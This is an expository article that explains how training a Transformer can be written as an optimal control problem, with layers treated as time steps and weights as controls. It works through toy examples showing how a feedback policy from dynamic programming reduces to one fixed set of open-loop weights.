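# Can the weights of a trained Transformer be read as open-loop optimal controls?

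## What are open-loop and closed-loop control, and how do they apply to a Transformer?

Control theory is the study of how to steer systems that change over time, such as a rocket, a chemical reactor or the temperature of a room. In open-loop control, the designer chooses the whole sequence of actions before the run starts, and the sequence stays the same whatever happens afterwards, as with a toaster on a timer. In closed-loop control, also called feedback control, the designer supplies a rule that computes each action from the system's current state, as a thermostat does using the room's temperature.

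A Transformer is the neural network behind most large language models. Its input passes through a stack of layers, each of which transforms it according to stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. Since the 1980s, some researchers have described neural network training in terms of control, treating the layers as moments in time and the weights as steering actions. In *An Optimal Control Approach to Transformer Training*, Akman, Saldi and Yüksel (2026) apply this description to Transformers. They argue that the frozen weights are open-loop controls, and that a designer can obtain the best ones through a feedback policy. The significance of that claim depends on how control theorists define "open-loop" and "feedback policy".

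### Plans and rules

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design*, give the standard definitions for systems that change continuously. For a system that moves in steps, they come out as follows. The *state* $x_t$ is the list of numbers that describes the system at step $t$. The *control* $u_t$ is the quantity that the designer chooses at that step. The *dynamics* are the formula that produces the next state from the two of them, $x_{t+1} = f(t, x_t, u_t)$, and the *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps. The *cost* is the number that the designer wants to make small. It can have two parts:

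$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L(t, x_t, u_t) + M(x_T).$$

The sum is the running cost, such as fuel, which builds up over time. The last term is the final cost, which depends only on the system's final state.

An open-loop optimal control is a sequence $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$ that minimises this cost from one given starting state. It is a function only of time. A closed-loop policy is a function of both time and state, so it specifies a control for every state the system might be in at step $t$.

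A small example shows the difference between open-loop and closed-loop control. The state is a single number that starts at $x_0 = 1$, follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, and must reach 0 in two steps. Any two controls that add up to −1 will do this, so suppose the designer also wants to minimize effort, measured by the sum of their squares. The open-loop solution is the plan (−0.5, −0.5). A closed-loop rule that does the same job is $u_0 = -x_0/2$, then $u_1 = -x_1$, which moves the state toward 0 by the remaining distance divided by the number of steps left.

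If nothing disturbs the system, the plan and the rule produce the same two actions, so you can't tell from the actions alone which one produced them. If a disturbance adds 0.2 after the first step, the state is 0.7 instead of 0.5. The plan still applies −0.5 and ends at 0.2, while the rule applies −0.7 and ends at 0. The plan and the rule also differ when the starting point changes, as the last two rows show.

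| | $x_0$ | $u_0$ | $x_1$ | $u_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, undisturbed | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Rule, undisturbed | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Plan, 0.2 added after step one | 1 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rule, 0.2 added after step one | 1 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Plan, different start | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Rule, different start | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

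An *initial-data-dependent open-loop policy* falls between the two. It computes both actions from the starting state, $(-x_0/2, -x_0/2)$, and doesn't change them afterward. From the new starting point of 2, it gives (−1, −1) and reaches the target, as the rule does. But if the 0.2 is added along the way, it misses by 0.2, as the plan does.

Designers use open-loop controls mainly because finding them takes much less computation than finding a closed-loop policy. Zhang and colleagues explain that solvers can find open-loop controls even when the state has many dimensions, because the solvers only have to deal with one starting point. A closed-loop policy needs an answer for every state, and the traditional numerical methods for finding one become unworkable as the number of dimensions grows. However, a closed-loop policy handles many starting states and holds up better against disturbances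 and errors in the model of the system.

A closed-loop policy also gives an open-loop control for each starting state, which is the list of actions the policy takes when run from that state. If the system has no disturbances, replaying those actions from the same state reproduces the run exactly. Akman and colleagues rely heavily on this fact because a Transformer's layers are, mathematically, a system without disturbances.

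### Inside a Transformer

*Deep learning from a control vantage point*, an October 2026 survey by Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, describes the Transformer architecture for readers who know control theory but not neural networks. A program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that also encodes the token's position in the text. Each layer then changes all the vectors in two stages.

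The first stage, *attention*, moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how strongly the second should influence the first. The softmax function turns these scores into positive proportions that add up to one, and the first token receives the average of all the values in those proportions. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on earlier parts of the text. Real models also run several such mechanisms side by side in each layer. The word "weights" refers to the matrices, which stay the same for every input even though the proportions change.

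The second stage, the *feed-forward* part, processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Neither stage replaces the vectors it works on. Each one computes a change and adds it to what was there before, which is why practitioners speak of a *residual* addition. If $Z_t$ stands for all the token vectors on arrival at layer $t$, $A_t$ for attention, $R_t$ for the feed-forward part and $N$ for a normalisation that keeps the vectors to a comparable size, then one layer is

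$$\tilde Z_t = N\big(Z_t + A_t(Z_t)\big), \qquad Z_{t+1} = N\big(\tilde Z_t + R_t(\tilde Z_t)\big).$$

Without the normalisation, this has the form "new state = old state + change", like $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ in the small example. An important difference is that the change in the small example is the control itself, while the change in a Transformer depends on both the weights and the token vectors, so the same weights move different inputs in different directions.

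After the last layer, an output map converts the final vectors into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. To generate text, a program picks the next token using these probabilities, appends it, and sends the longer text through the same layers again.

Training needs a data set of inputs with correct answers. For a language model, the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text. A *loss* function measures how bad the network's answer was; the usual loss is high when the network assigned a low probability to the correct token. In gradient descent, the training program computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Backpropagation, a close relative of older methods in optimal control, computes these sensitivities from the last layer back to the first.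 When training ends, the developer freezes the weights, so the network applies the same matrices to every prompt from every user.

### The dictionary

With both vocabularies in place, the translation is short.

| Control theory | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Time step | Layer |
| Horizon | Number of layers |
| State | All token vectors at a given layer |
| Starting state | The input, as vectors |
| Control | The weights of one layer |
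| Dynamics | The fixed formula that combines weights and vectors |
| Final cost | Training loss |

"Time" here means depth in the network. In the table above, a complete run of the system is a single pass from the first layer to the last, and its control sequence is the full set of weights. Time in this sense is easy to confuse with two other sequences, the words the model produces and the updates made during training. Control theorists have studied both of those too. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, for example, describe work in which a feedback controller adjusts the size of the training updates, with the training algorithm as the system under control.

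The table has no row for running cost. In *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, E (2017) points out that a penalty on the size of the weights would serve as the running cost, much as the sum of squares did in the small example.

E also called the resulting problem a "control problem of an unusual type", because training has to find a single sequence of weights that works for every example in the data set at once, whereas an engineer normally steers one system from one starting state. Control theorists would describe this as many copies of the system running side by side under a *shared control*.

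The small example shows how restrictive this can be. If one copy starts at 1 and another at 2, no single plan can bring both to 0, because every plan shifts both copies by the same amount. The best compromise (in squared error) is a total shift of −1.5, which leaves the copies at −0.5 and 0.5. E worked through a continuous version, a one-dimensional system in which the control multiplies a fixed function of the state, and found a "severe constraint" on what one shared control could achieve.

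A deep network can still move two inputs quite differently with one set of weights, because its states have many dimensions and its layers are nonlinear. The survey by Rodríguez Abella and colleagues reports a result by two of its co-authors, Tabuada and Gharesifard, on how far this goes. They studied residual networks, a simpler relative of the Transformer without attention, in the idealised limit of infinitely many thin layers. They showed that, for a large class of nonlinear functions and under some technical assumptions, one open-loop control can carry almost any finite set of samples exactly to its targets. This doesn't establish that training finds weights that do this.

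### Where the dictionary came from

Researchers connected neural networks to optimal control decades before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Yann LeCun's 1988 paper *A theoretical framework for back-propagation* derived backpropagation in a framework borrowed from optimal control, and acknowledged that control theorists had used the method long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, observed that joining all the training cases into one large network, with one output per case, gives a standard discrete-time optimal control problem, to which gradient formulas by Kelley and Bryson from the early 1960s apply. At about the same time, Farotimi, Dembo and Kailath at Stanford used control methods to compute weights that vary over time, in *Neural Network Weight Matrix Synthesis Using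 Optimal Control Techniques*.

In *Hebbian Rules in Neural Networks*, Aubin (1994) already treated the network's signals as the states and its "synaptic matrices" (the weights) as the controls, and wrote that in a multi-layer network the "layers play the role of time". The present-day reading of a Transformer is the same, apart from the attention mechanism.

The idea came back in 2017 through residual networks, which had become common by then. Several researchers had noticed that the update in these networks, old state plus a small change, looks just like the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation. E proposed to start from the differential equation, treated deep networks as its step-by-step approximation, and called the adjustable function of time in the equation "the control". Haber and Ruthotto had a more practical aim in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*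 (2017). Gradients in deep networks tend to explode or vanish, and they traced this to the stability of the underlying equation. They described learning as *parameter estimation* for a dynamical system, a phrase that suggests measuring an unknown property of the system more than steering it. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017), which Haber and Ruthotto co-wrote, presents parameter estimation and control as alternative descriptions.

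If layers are treated as time steps, a parameter with a separate value at every layer is a function of time, like a control.

Li and Hao, in *An Optimal Control Approach to Deep Learning* (2018), dropped the differential equation and wrote training directly as a control problem in discrete steps, one per layer. They describe the dynamics as "almost decoupled" across the training examples: each example follows its own path through the layers, under weights that all of them share. (Attention couples the tokens within one example, but it does not couple one example to another.)

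Rodríguez Abella and colleagues call training a residual network an "open-loop control design problem". In the limit of many thin layers, the network's weights become a function that assigns a matrix to each moment between 0 and 1. It is natural to regard this function as a control input because it has to be designed, and the control is open-loop because the function depends on time alone. Later in their survey, they also write a Transformer's attention as a differential equation with weight matrices that depend on time.

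### Three separate claims

To call trained weights "open-loop optimal controls" is to make three claims, and they can fail separately.

One can treat the weights as controls, as the dictionary shows, but other choices are possible. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues contrast their setting with earlier work on neural networks in which the weights were constant and the control was an external signal to the neurons. What counts as the control depends on who is choosing and when. A developer chooses the weights during training, while a user with a finished model can choose only the prompt.

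A trained Transformer's weights seem to be open-loop controls because they are frozen and do not react to the prompt. But the training program computed them by repeatedly running the data through the network and correcting the result, which resembles feedback. The attention proportions also change with every input. Whether either of these makes the network closed-loop depends on which parts are counted as the control and which as the system.

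Trained weights are not necessarily optimal controls. In the small example, (−0.3, −0.3) meets the definition of an open-loop control but is a poor one, since it stops at 0.4. An optimal control has the lowest cost of all available controls. Akman and colleagues note that the usual guarantee that gradient descent reaches this minimum requires a smooth and convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have.

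## How is training a Transformer written as a control problem?

Akman and colleagues start with what one layer does to one token and build up to a control problem that covers the whole training set.

### One layer as one step

Take a sequence of $N$ tokens, and write $x_t^i$ for the vector of the token at position $i$ when it arrives at layer $t$. For each token, the layer computes

$$g_t^i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_t^{ij}\,V_t x_t^j + W_t\,\sigma(A_t x_t^i + b_t),$$

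where

$$a_t^{ij} = \frac{\exp(\beta s_t^{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}\exp(\beta s_t^{il})}, \qquad s_t^{ij} = (Q_t x_t^i)\cdot(K_t x_t^j).$$

The term with $\sigma$ is the feed-forward stage. Its first matrix, $A_t$, usually increases the number of entries in the vector, and its second, $W_t$, restores the original number. The vector $b_t$ is a shift, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative entries with zero.

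The sum over $j$ is attention. $Q_t$, $K_t$ and $V_t$ are the query, key and value matrices, $s_t^{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for token $i$, and $a_t^{ij}$ is the resulting proportion. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply attention favours the highest scores. Ordinary Transformers set it to one over the square root of the key vectors' dimension.

In the first version of the paper, $g_t^i$ is the token's next state. The revised version is closer to a real Transformer because it adds $g_t^i$ to the old vector:

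$$x_{t+1}^i = \Pi\big(x_t^i + g_t^i\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings any vector that has left a bounded set $S$ back into it.

The control at layer $t$ is the bundle $U_t = (W_t, A_t, b_t, Q_t, K_t, V_t)$. In the small example of the previous section, a control was a single number. Here, $U_t$ contains about 6.5 million numbers if the token vectors have length 768, as in the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, and the feed-forward stage is four times as long.

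An ordinary layer applies attention first and then feeds the result to the feed-forward stage, whereas here both stages read the same vectors at once. This change loses little, because if the designer sets $W_t$ to zero at one step and $V_t$ to zero at the next, two steps of the revised model are equivalent to one ordinary layer, as long as no vector leaves $S$. The model also has only one attention mechanism per layer, though according to the paper the formulation extends to several. It has no normalisation, but the projection partly replaces it by keeping the vectors bounded.

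### One control for every token

The training set consists of $K$ input sequences, each paired with a label, which is the sequence of $N$ vectors that the network should produce. So each layer receives $KN$ tokens, and the same $U_t$ acts on all of them.

Within a sequence, this sharing is part of the architecture, since a Transformer multiplies every token by the same matrices. Weights are also shared across sequences because a designer who picked separate weights for each training sequence might fit every one of them but would have no weights to apply to a new input.

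Tokens in different sequences never influence each other's movement, but Akman and colleagues let the rule that picks the control $U_t$ use the state of every token in every sequence, at the current layer and all earlier ones. They justify this by noting that ordinary training also pools information from all tokens and samples. They exclude rules that pick weights at random, because the weights of a finished network must be definite numbers.

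One shared control can move different sequences in different directions. Suppose each token in a toy network is a single number between −1 and 1, and $W$, $Q$ and $K$ are zero. The feed-forward term then vanishes and all the attention scores are equal, so each token moves by $v$ times the average of its sequence, where $v$ is the only entry of $V$. If the training set contains the sequences (0, 1) and (0, −1), their averages are 0.5 and −0.5. With $v = -1$, the first becomes (−0.5, 0.5) and the second becomes (0.5, −0.5).

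The same control moved the two zeros in opposite directions. In the previous section's example, a shared plan could only shift both copies by the same amount. Attention loosens that restriction because a token's movement depends on its neighbours.

### From single tokens to a distribution

That dependence is a problem for Akman and colleagues, who want to use dynamic programming. This method solves a control problem backwards from the last step by working out the lowest final cost still attainable from every possible state. It requires the *Markov property*, which means that the current state and the control together determine the next state. A single token doesn't have this property. Both toy sequences contain a token at 0 and the same control acts on both, but one token moves to −0.5 and the other to 0.5.

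The authors' remedy is *lifting*. They replace the individual tokens with their *empirical measure*, a probability distribution that puts equal mass on each token:

$$\mu_t = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \delta_{x_t^i},$$

where $\delta_x$ stands for a unit of mass at the point $x$. The sums in the attention formula are then averages over $\mu_t$, so the measure contains everything a layer needs to know about a token's neighbours. To get the next measure, one takes each lump of mass and moves it to where the layer sends a token at that point. Akman and colleagues write this operation as a map $\Phi$:

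$$\mu_{t+1} = \Phi(\mu_t, U_t).$$

The first toy sequence has half its mass at 0 and half at 1. Its average is 0.5, so the control $v=-1$ moves the two halves to −0.5 and 0.5. For the full training set, the state is the collection of $K$ measures, and the same $U_t$ updates each one through $\Phi$.

This is a McKean–Vlasov system, meaning that each particle's movement depends on the distribution of the whole population. Such systems often include random noise, but this one has none. The lifting is exact. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that applying attention to the tokens and then forming their measure gives the same result as forming the measure first and then applying lifted attention.

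### Restoring the word order

An empirical measure doesn't record the order of the tokens. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same measure if the vectors represent only the words. The toy sequences start with different measures, but after one layer both have half their mass at −0.5 and half at 0.5. The lifted system has merged the two sequences, so no later control could send them to different labels.

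Akman and colleagues therefore attach a position to each token before lifting. A token's state becomes the pair $(p_i, x_t^i)$, and each layer changes $x_t^i$ but not $p_i$. In the first version of the paper, $p_i$ is the number $i/N$. The revised version also considers *one-hot* positions, in which $p_i$ is a list of $N$ entries with a 1 in place $i$ and 0 elsewhere.

With the positions attached, the measure carries the same information as the ordered list of vectors. That list also has the Markov property, so lifting to measures isn't the only way to get it. Measures become more useful when the number of tokens varies. *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2024) uses them to compare sequences of different lengths and to extend attention to infinitely many tokens. Akman and colleagues keep $N$ fixed, so at this stage their lifted problem is mostly the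 ordinary one in different notation.

In the first version of the paper, the weight matrices multiply only $x_t^i$, and the position $p_i$ is only a label that has no effect on the layer. The same is true in a follow-up by the same authors, *Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (2026).

As a result, if the vectors contain no information about position, two copies of the same word in a sequence start with the same vector, get the same update at every layer, and finish in the same place, whatever the weights. If their labels are 1 and −1, the best the network can do is to end both at 0, with a squared error of 1 each. Real Transformers avoid this by giving the layers information about position, typically through the vectors. In the revised version, the weights take $p_i$ as input along with $x_t^i$, which also solves the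 problem.

### Matching outputs to labels

The training loss in this model is the average squared distance between each token's final vector and its label $y^{i,k}$, where $k$ numbers the training sequences:

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|x_T^{i,k}-y^{i,k}\big\|^2 .$$

In the lifted problem the outputs are measures, so the authors turn each label sequence into a measure $\nu^k$ as well, with mass $1/N$ on each pair $(p_i, y^{i,k})$. They then need a distance between two measures, and they use a version of the *Wasserstein distance*. Its square is the lowest average cost of moving the mass of one measure onto the other. When both measures consist of $N$ equal lumps, finding it amounts to finding the best one-to-one matching $\pi$ between outputs and labels:

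$$W_{2,\lambda}(\mu,\nu)^2 = \min_{\pi}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\big\|x^i-y^{\pi(i)}\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big|p_i-p_{\pi(i)}\big|^2\Big).$$

$\lambda$ sets the penalty for matching an output with a label from a different position. If $\lambda$ were zero, a network that produced the right vectors in the wrong order would have a loss of zero. If $\lambda$ is high enough, the optimal matching pairs every output with the label at its own position. The position term then disappears, leaving the ordinary loss for that sequence.

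To see how high $\lambda$ must be, let $\operatorname{diam}(S)$ be the largest distance between two points of $S$, and let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between two different positions. Matching a token with the label of another position can save at most $\operatorname{diam}(S)^2$ on the vectors, and it adds at least $\lambda\delta^2$ for the positions. Every mismatch therefore costs more than it saves if

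$$\lambda > \frac{\operatorname{diam}(S)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Two one-hot positions differ by 1 in exactly two entries, so they lie $\sqrt2$ apart and $\delta^2 = 2$. The toy tokens lie between −1 and 1, so the diameter is 2 and the condition becomes $\lambda > 4/2 = 2$.

A smaller threshold would not work in this case. Suppose the network outputs (1, −1) and the label is (−1, 1). Matching in place costs 4 per token, and swapping costs $2\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the swap is cheaper and the squared distance is 2, half the true loss. At $\lambda = 3$ the swap costs 6, so matching in place is cheaper and the squared distance is 4, the true loss.

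With positions $i/N$, the gap $\delta$ is $1/N$, so $\lambda$ must exceed $N^2\operatorname{diam}(S)^2$. For 1,000 toy tokens, that is 4 million. The first version of the paper required only $\lambda > \tfrac{N}{2}\operatorname{diam}(S)^2$, or 2,000 for the same tokens, which is too low. The revised version fixes this error. For two tokens, the original condition would allow $\lambda = 5$, and the swap in the example above would cost 1.25 instead of 4.

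The complete training problem is to find

$$\min\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} W_{2,\lambda}\big(\mu_T^k,\nu^k\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_{t+1}^k=\Phi(\mu_t^k,U_t)\ \text{ for all } k \text{ and } t.$$

The problem has a final cost but no running cost. Akman and colleagues restrict $U_t$ to a *compact* set, one that is bounded and includes its boundary, instead of penalising large weights. They first look for the best feedback policy, then obtain the fixed weights from it.

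The Wasserstein distance is more convenient than necessary here. Because every token carries its position, one could instead compare each output directly with the label at that position and average over the measure, which gives the ordinary loss without any $\lambda$. The same comparison would work with other losses, including the language-modeling loss, if a final map from vectors to probabilities were added. Akman and colleagues say that their analysis needs only a continuous loss.

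### What the model leaves out

The authors name three features of practical Transformers that their model lacks: sequences of varying length, learned positions and causal masks.

The formulation looks easy to extend to sequences of different lengths, at least within the training set. The cost compares each sequence only with its own label, and the attention formula works for any number of tokens. The training set could therefore mix lengths, with each sequence's mass split equally among its tokens and all positions taken from one shared list. Each sequence would then count equally in the cost, regardless of length.

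Learned position vectors are trained along with the other weights, so in control terms they would be one more control, applied once before the first layer. They could become part of $x_0^i$, while the fixed tags $p_i$ stayed to match outputs to labels. The table that turns words into vectors could be treated as a control in the same way. Developers normally train that table too, but in this model the starting vectors are data.

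The causal mask, which keeps a token from drawing on later ones, matters more because models that generate text depend on it. Akman and colleagues say that their proof fails with such a mask because the mask is discontinuous. The proof needs $\Phi$ to be continuous, so that a small change in the measure or the weights makes only a small change in the next measure. They say a smooth mask would avoid the problem but change the model.

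Masking calls into question the dynamic programming method, but not the existence of a best set of weights. For a fixed training set, the loss of a masked network is still a continuous function of its weights, so it has a minimum if the weights are restricted to a compact set.

### Does a causal mask break continuity?

The objection is right for positions on a continuous line. A token at position 0.5 can't attend to one at 0.501, but it can if that token moves to 0.5. An arbitrarily small shift can therefore switch the attention between them on or off.

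In this model, however, the positions form a finite set, and any two of them are at least $\delta$ apart. A shift smaller than $\delta$ cannot move a token from one position to another, so the mask is locally constant and therefore continuous. The numerator and denominator of the attention formula are then continuous by the lemma that Akman and colleagues use for the unmasked case.

The remaining step is the division, whose denominator stays above a fixed positive number when there is no mask. With a mask, the denominator for a token at position $p$ counts only the mass at positions up to $p$, so it can be zero, because the lifted problem allows measures with no mass there. Suppose a measure has mass $\varepsilon$ at position 1 and the rest at position 2. The token at position 1 can attend only to itself, so its attention term is $V$ if its vector is 1 and $-V$ if its vector is −1, however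 small $\varepsilon$ is. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, both cases approach the same measure but keep different attention terms. The rule that moves a single token is therefore discontinuous at measures with no mass up to that token's position, but only there.

Requiring equal mass at every position removes these cases. Training sequences already meet this requirement, because each starts with mass $1/N$ at every position and the layers never change the positions. Every token can then attend to at least $1/N$ of the mass, so the denominator can't approach zero. The measures with equal mass at every position form a compact set that $\Phi$ maps into itself, so one could run the dynamic programming on that set alone.

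The map $\Phi$ seems continuous even without this requirement. The rule for a single token loses continuity only at positions where the mass shrinks to zero, and that mass hardly affects the next measure, wherever the layer sends it. If this is correct, the mask does not invalidate the paper's existence proof for a model with finitely many positions.

This argument is not a published theorem about their model, but related results suggest the same conclusion. Castin and colleagues handle masked attention by adding a position coordinate to each token, and they define distance only between measures with the same mass at each position. They prove that masked attention is *Lipschitz* in this distance, a stronger property than continuity, so the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The squared-cost version of their distance equals $W_{2,\lambda}$ between two sequences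 with one token per position when $\lambda$ is above the threshold.

Furuya and colleagues, who allow positions anywhere between 0 and 1, need extra conditions for masked attention. They require either some mass at the first position or a fixed distribution of positions, and they limit how quickly tokens vary with position. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) likewise treats a masked layer with finitely many tokens as well behaved on bounded states. Its singularity appears only in the continuous limit, at the start of the sequence, where a token has almost nothing before it to attend to.

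## How does a feedback policy become one fixed set of weights?

Akman and colleagues use dynamic programming to define the best feedback policy for the training set. They then run that policy once on the training data and keep the controls it produces as the fixed weights. Both steps are simple enough to do by hand for a network with two layers and two training inputs.

### A network with two inputs

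The training inputs are the numbers 1 and 3, and the target for both is 0. Each layer adds the same control $u_t$ to both numbers, $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, and no control may exceed 1.5 in size. The loss is the average of the two squared final errors. Each input has only one token and there is no attention, so the state is just the pair of numbers, and lifting it to measures would add nothing.

The average of the squares of two numbers is $m^2 + d^2$, where $m$ is their average and $d$ is half the distance between them. A shared control moves both numbers by the same amount, so it changes $m$ but leaves $d$ at 1. The loss therefore can't fall below 1, and the best training can do is bring $m$ to 0.

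### Solving from the last layer backwards

Dynamic programming gives every state at every layer a *cost-to-go*, the lowest final loss still attainable from there. Write $\boldsymbol\mu = (\mu^1,\dots,\mu^K)$ for the measures of all $K$ training sequences, and $\boldsymbol\Phi(\boldsymbol\mu, U)$ for the measures that result when a layer with weights $U$ acts on each of them. The equations are

$$C_T(\boldsymbol\mu) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} W_{2,\lambda}(\mu^k,\nu^k)^2, \qquad C_t(\boldsymbol\mu) = \min_{U}\, C_{t+1}\big(\boldsymbol\Phi(\boldsymbol\mu,U)\big).$$

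After the last layer, there are no weights left to choose, so the cost-to-go is the loss. At each earlier layer, the cost-to-go is the minimum, over that layer's weights $U$, of the cost-to-go at the next layer. The feedback policy $\gamma_t$ maps $\boldsymbol\mu$ to a $U$ that attains this minimum.

In the two-input network, $C_2 = m^2 + d^2$. When $m$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5, the best second control cancels the average, $\gamma_1 = -m$, so $C_1 = d^2$. The first control then only has to bring the average into that range. From the pair (1, 3), whose average is 2, every $u_0$ between −1.5 and −0.5 does so. Because many first controls are optimal, the designer has to pick one. Suppose the rule is to move the average halfway to zero, $\gamma_0 = -m/2$, which is optimal for every pair with an average between −3 and 3.

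From (1, 3), this policy first applies −1, which gives (0, 2). The average is now 1, so it applies −1 again and ends at (−1, 1) with a loss of 1, the lowest possible. Another optimal policy shifts the pair as far as it can in the first layer. It applies −1.5 and then −0.5, ending at the same pair.

Akman and colleagues prove that all of these minima exist in a Transformer whose token vectors and weights come from compact sets. The proof works backwards from the loss $C_T$, which is continuous. If $C_{t+1}$ is continuous, then so is $C_{t+1}(\boldsymbol\Phi(\boldsymbol\mu,U))$, because $\boldsymbol\Phi$ is continuous, and a continuous function on a compact set of weights attains its minimum. The minimum value also varies continuously with $\boldsymbol\mu$, so the same step works one layer earlier. A textbook theorem by Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre then guarantees that one minimiser can be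 selected for each state in a measurable (mathematically well-behaved) way. The selected controls make up an optimal feedback policy.

The policy uses only the current state. The paper first allows rules that also use all earlier states and weights, then cites a 1964 result by David Blackwell to show that this extra information can't lower the loss when the current state and the control determine the next state.

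### Running the policy forwards

The training data fix the starting state $\boldsymbol\mu_0$. The first control is $U_0 = \gamma_0(\boldsymbol\mu_0)$, and the next state is $\boldsymbol\mu_1 = \boldsymbol\Phi(\boldsymbol\mu_0, U_0)$. The second control follows by substitution:

$$U_1 = \gamma_1(\boldsymbol\mu_1) = \gamma_1\Big(\boldsymbol\Phi\big(\boldsymbol\mu_0,\, \gamma_0(\boldsymbol\mu_0)\big)\Big) = g_1(\boldsymbol\mu_0).$$

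The current state $\boldsymbol\mu_1$ has dropped out, leaving a function of the starting data alone, $g_1$. Repeating the substitution at each layer gives $U_t = g_t(\boldsymbol\mu_0)$. In a follow-up paper, Akman and colleagues say this works because the initial data are fixed before training starts and the dynamics are deterministic.

For a pair $(a, b)$ in the small network, the first control is $-m/2 = -(a+b)/4$, which halves the average. The second control cancels the remaining half, so it is also $-(a+b)/4$. Thus $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the same function here, and both give −1 for (1, 3). A developer can now store the numbers (−1, −1) and discard the policy.

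The fixed weights reach the same loss as the policy, because they are the policy's own actions. It also follows that the best policy and the best fixed sequence have equal loss. Without noise, any feedback policy run from the training data produces one definite sequence of weights, and the loss depends only on that sequence, so no policy can beat the best sequence. In the other direction, a fixed sequence is itself a feedback policy, one that happens to ignore the state, so no sequence can beat the best policy. Writing out the dynamic programming equations in full leads to the same place:

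$$C_0(\boldsymbol\mu_0) = \min_{U_0}\,\min_{U_1}\cdots\min_{U_{T-1}}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} W_{2,\lambda}(\mu_T^k,\nu^k)^2.$$

This is the ordinary training problem, in which the developer minimises the loss over all weights at once.

Continuity and compactness guarantee that the loss has a minimum, so optimal weights exist even without the feedback policy. The backward equations are useful because they split one search over all layers into a separate search at each layer, and because they specify the best continuation from every state, including states that the training data never reach.

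The conversion discards that extra information. The weights (−1, −1) could equally have come from a rule that applies −1 whatever the state.

### Training data, labels and prompts

The "initial data" in $g_t$ are all the training inputs together. The formula does not include a user's prompt. The developer evaluates $g_t$ on the training set and stores the result before any prompt arrives. Akman and colleagues describe their policy as "closed loop in the distribution, but open loop in the realization", meaning that the weights depend on the collection of training examples but not on the particular input that the finished network receives.

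The labels are not an argument of $g_t$ either, but the weights still depend on them through the final cost $C_T$, which affects every earlier layer through the backward equations. If the target for the input 3 were 2 instead of 0, a total shift of −1 would bring both inputs exactly to their targets, and the halfway rule would produce the weights (−0.5, −0.5) with a loss of 0. The training inputs would be the same as before, but the new target would change the cost and therefore the function $g_t$.

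The labels could instead be part of the state. In *A Mean-Field Optimal Control Formulation of Deep Learning*, E, Han and Li (2018) pair each input with its target and pass both through the layers, which change only the input. Their state is the joint distribution of inputs and targets, so one feedback policy covers every possible labelling, whereas the formulation of Akman and colleagues requires a new policy for each new set of labels.

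The term "open-loop" does not by itself rule out weights that change with the prompt, because control theorists routinely let an open-loop control depend on the starting state. In O'Reilly's *Dynamic Programming*, a textbook chapter, the value of an open-loop control at a given time depends only on the starting state, not the current one. Chen (2019), in *Ordinary Differential Equations For Deep Learning*, also counts a rule that maps the starting state and the time to a control as open-loop. For a finished network that answers one prompt, the starting state is the prompt. A network that computed new weights from each prompt and then held them constant through all its layers would therefore be open-loop in this sense.

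In some networks, the weights depend on the input. *Go with the Flow* (2020) adds a controller to a *neural ODE*, a network whose layers form a continuous flow described by a differential equation. In one version, the controller computes the weights from the individual input, which the paper calls "data-conditioned" open-loop control. In another, it computes them from the current state as the input moves through the network, which is closed-loop control. Standard language models instead use the same stored weights for every prompt. Akman and colleagues therefore also need the weights to be *realised-input-independent*, and they meet this condition by evaluating $g_t$ once, on the training set.

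### Where the agreement ends

The conversion involves the feedback policy $\gamma_t$, the function $g_t$ of the initial data, and the stored numbers that $g_t$ gives for one training set. All three produce the same results on the original training pair. The table shows their results when the pair changes to (1, 4), and when a disturbance adds 0.5 to both numbers after the first layer.

| | Pair (1, 3) | Pair (1, 4) | Pair (1, 3), 0.5 added after layer one |
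|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback policy $\gamma_t$ | (−1, −1), loss 1 | (−1.25, −1.25), loss 2.25 | (−1, −1.5), loss 1 |
| Function of initial data $g_t$ | (−1, −1), loss 1 | (−1.25, −1.25), loss 2.25 | (−1, −1), loss 1.25 |
| Stored weights | (−1, −1), loss 1 | (−1, −1), loss 2.5 | (−1, −1), loss 1.25 |

Without noise, $\gamma_t$ and $g_t$ agree from every starting pair. The stored weights match them only from the pair that produced them or from another pair with the same average. Replacing the training set requires evaluating $g_t$ again, which corresponds to retraining the network.

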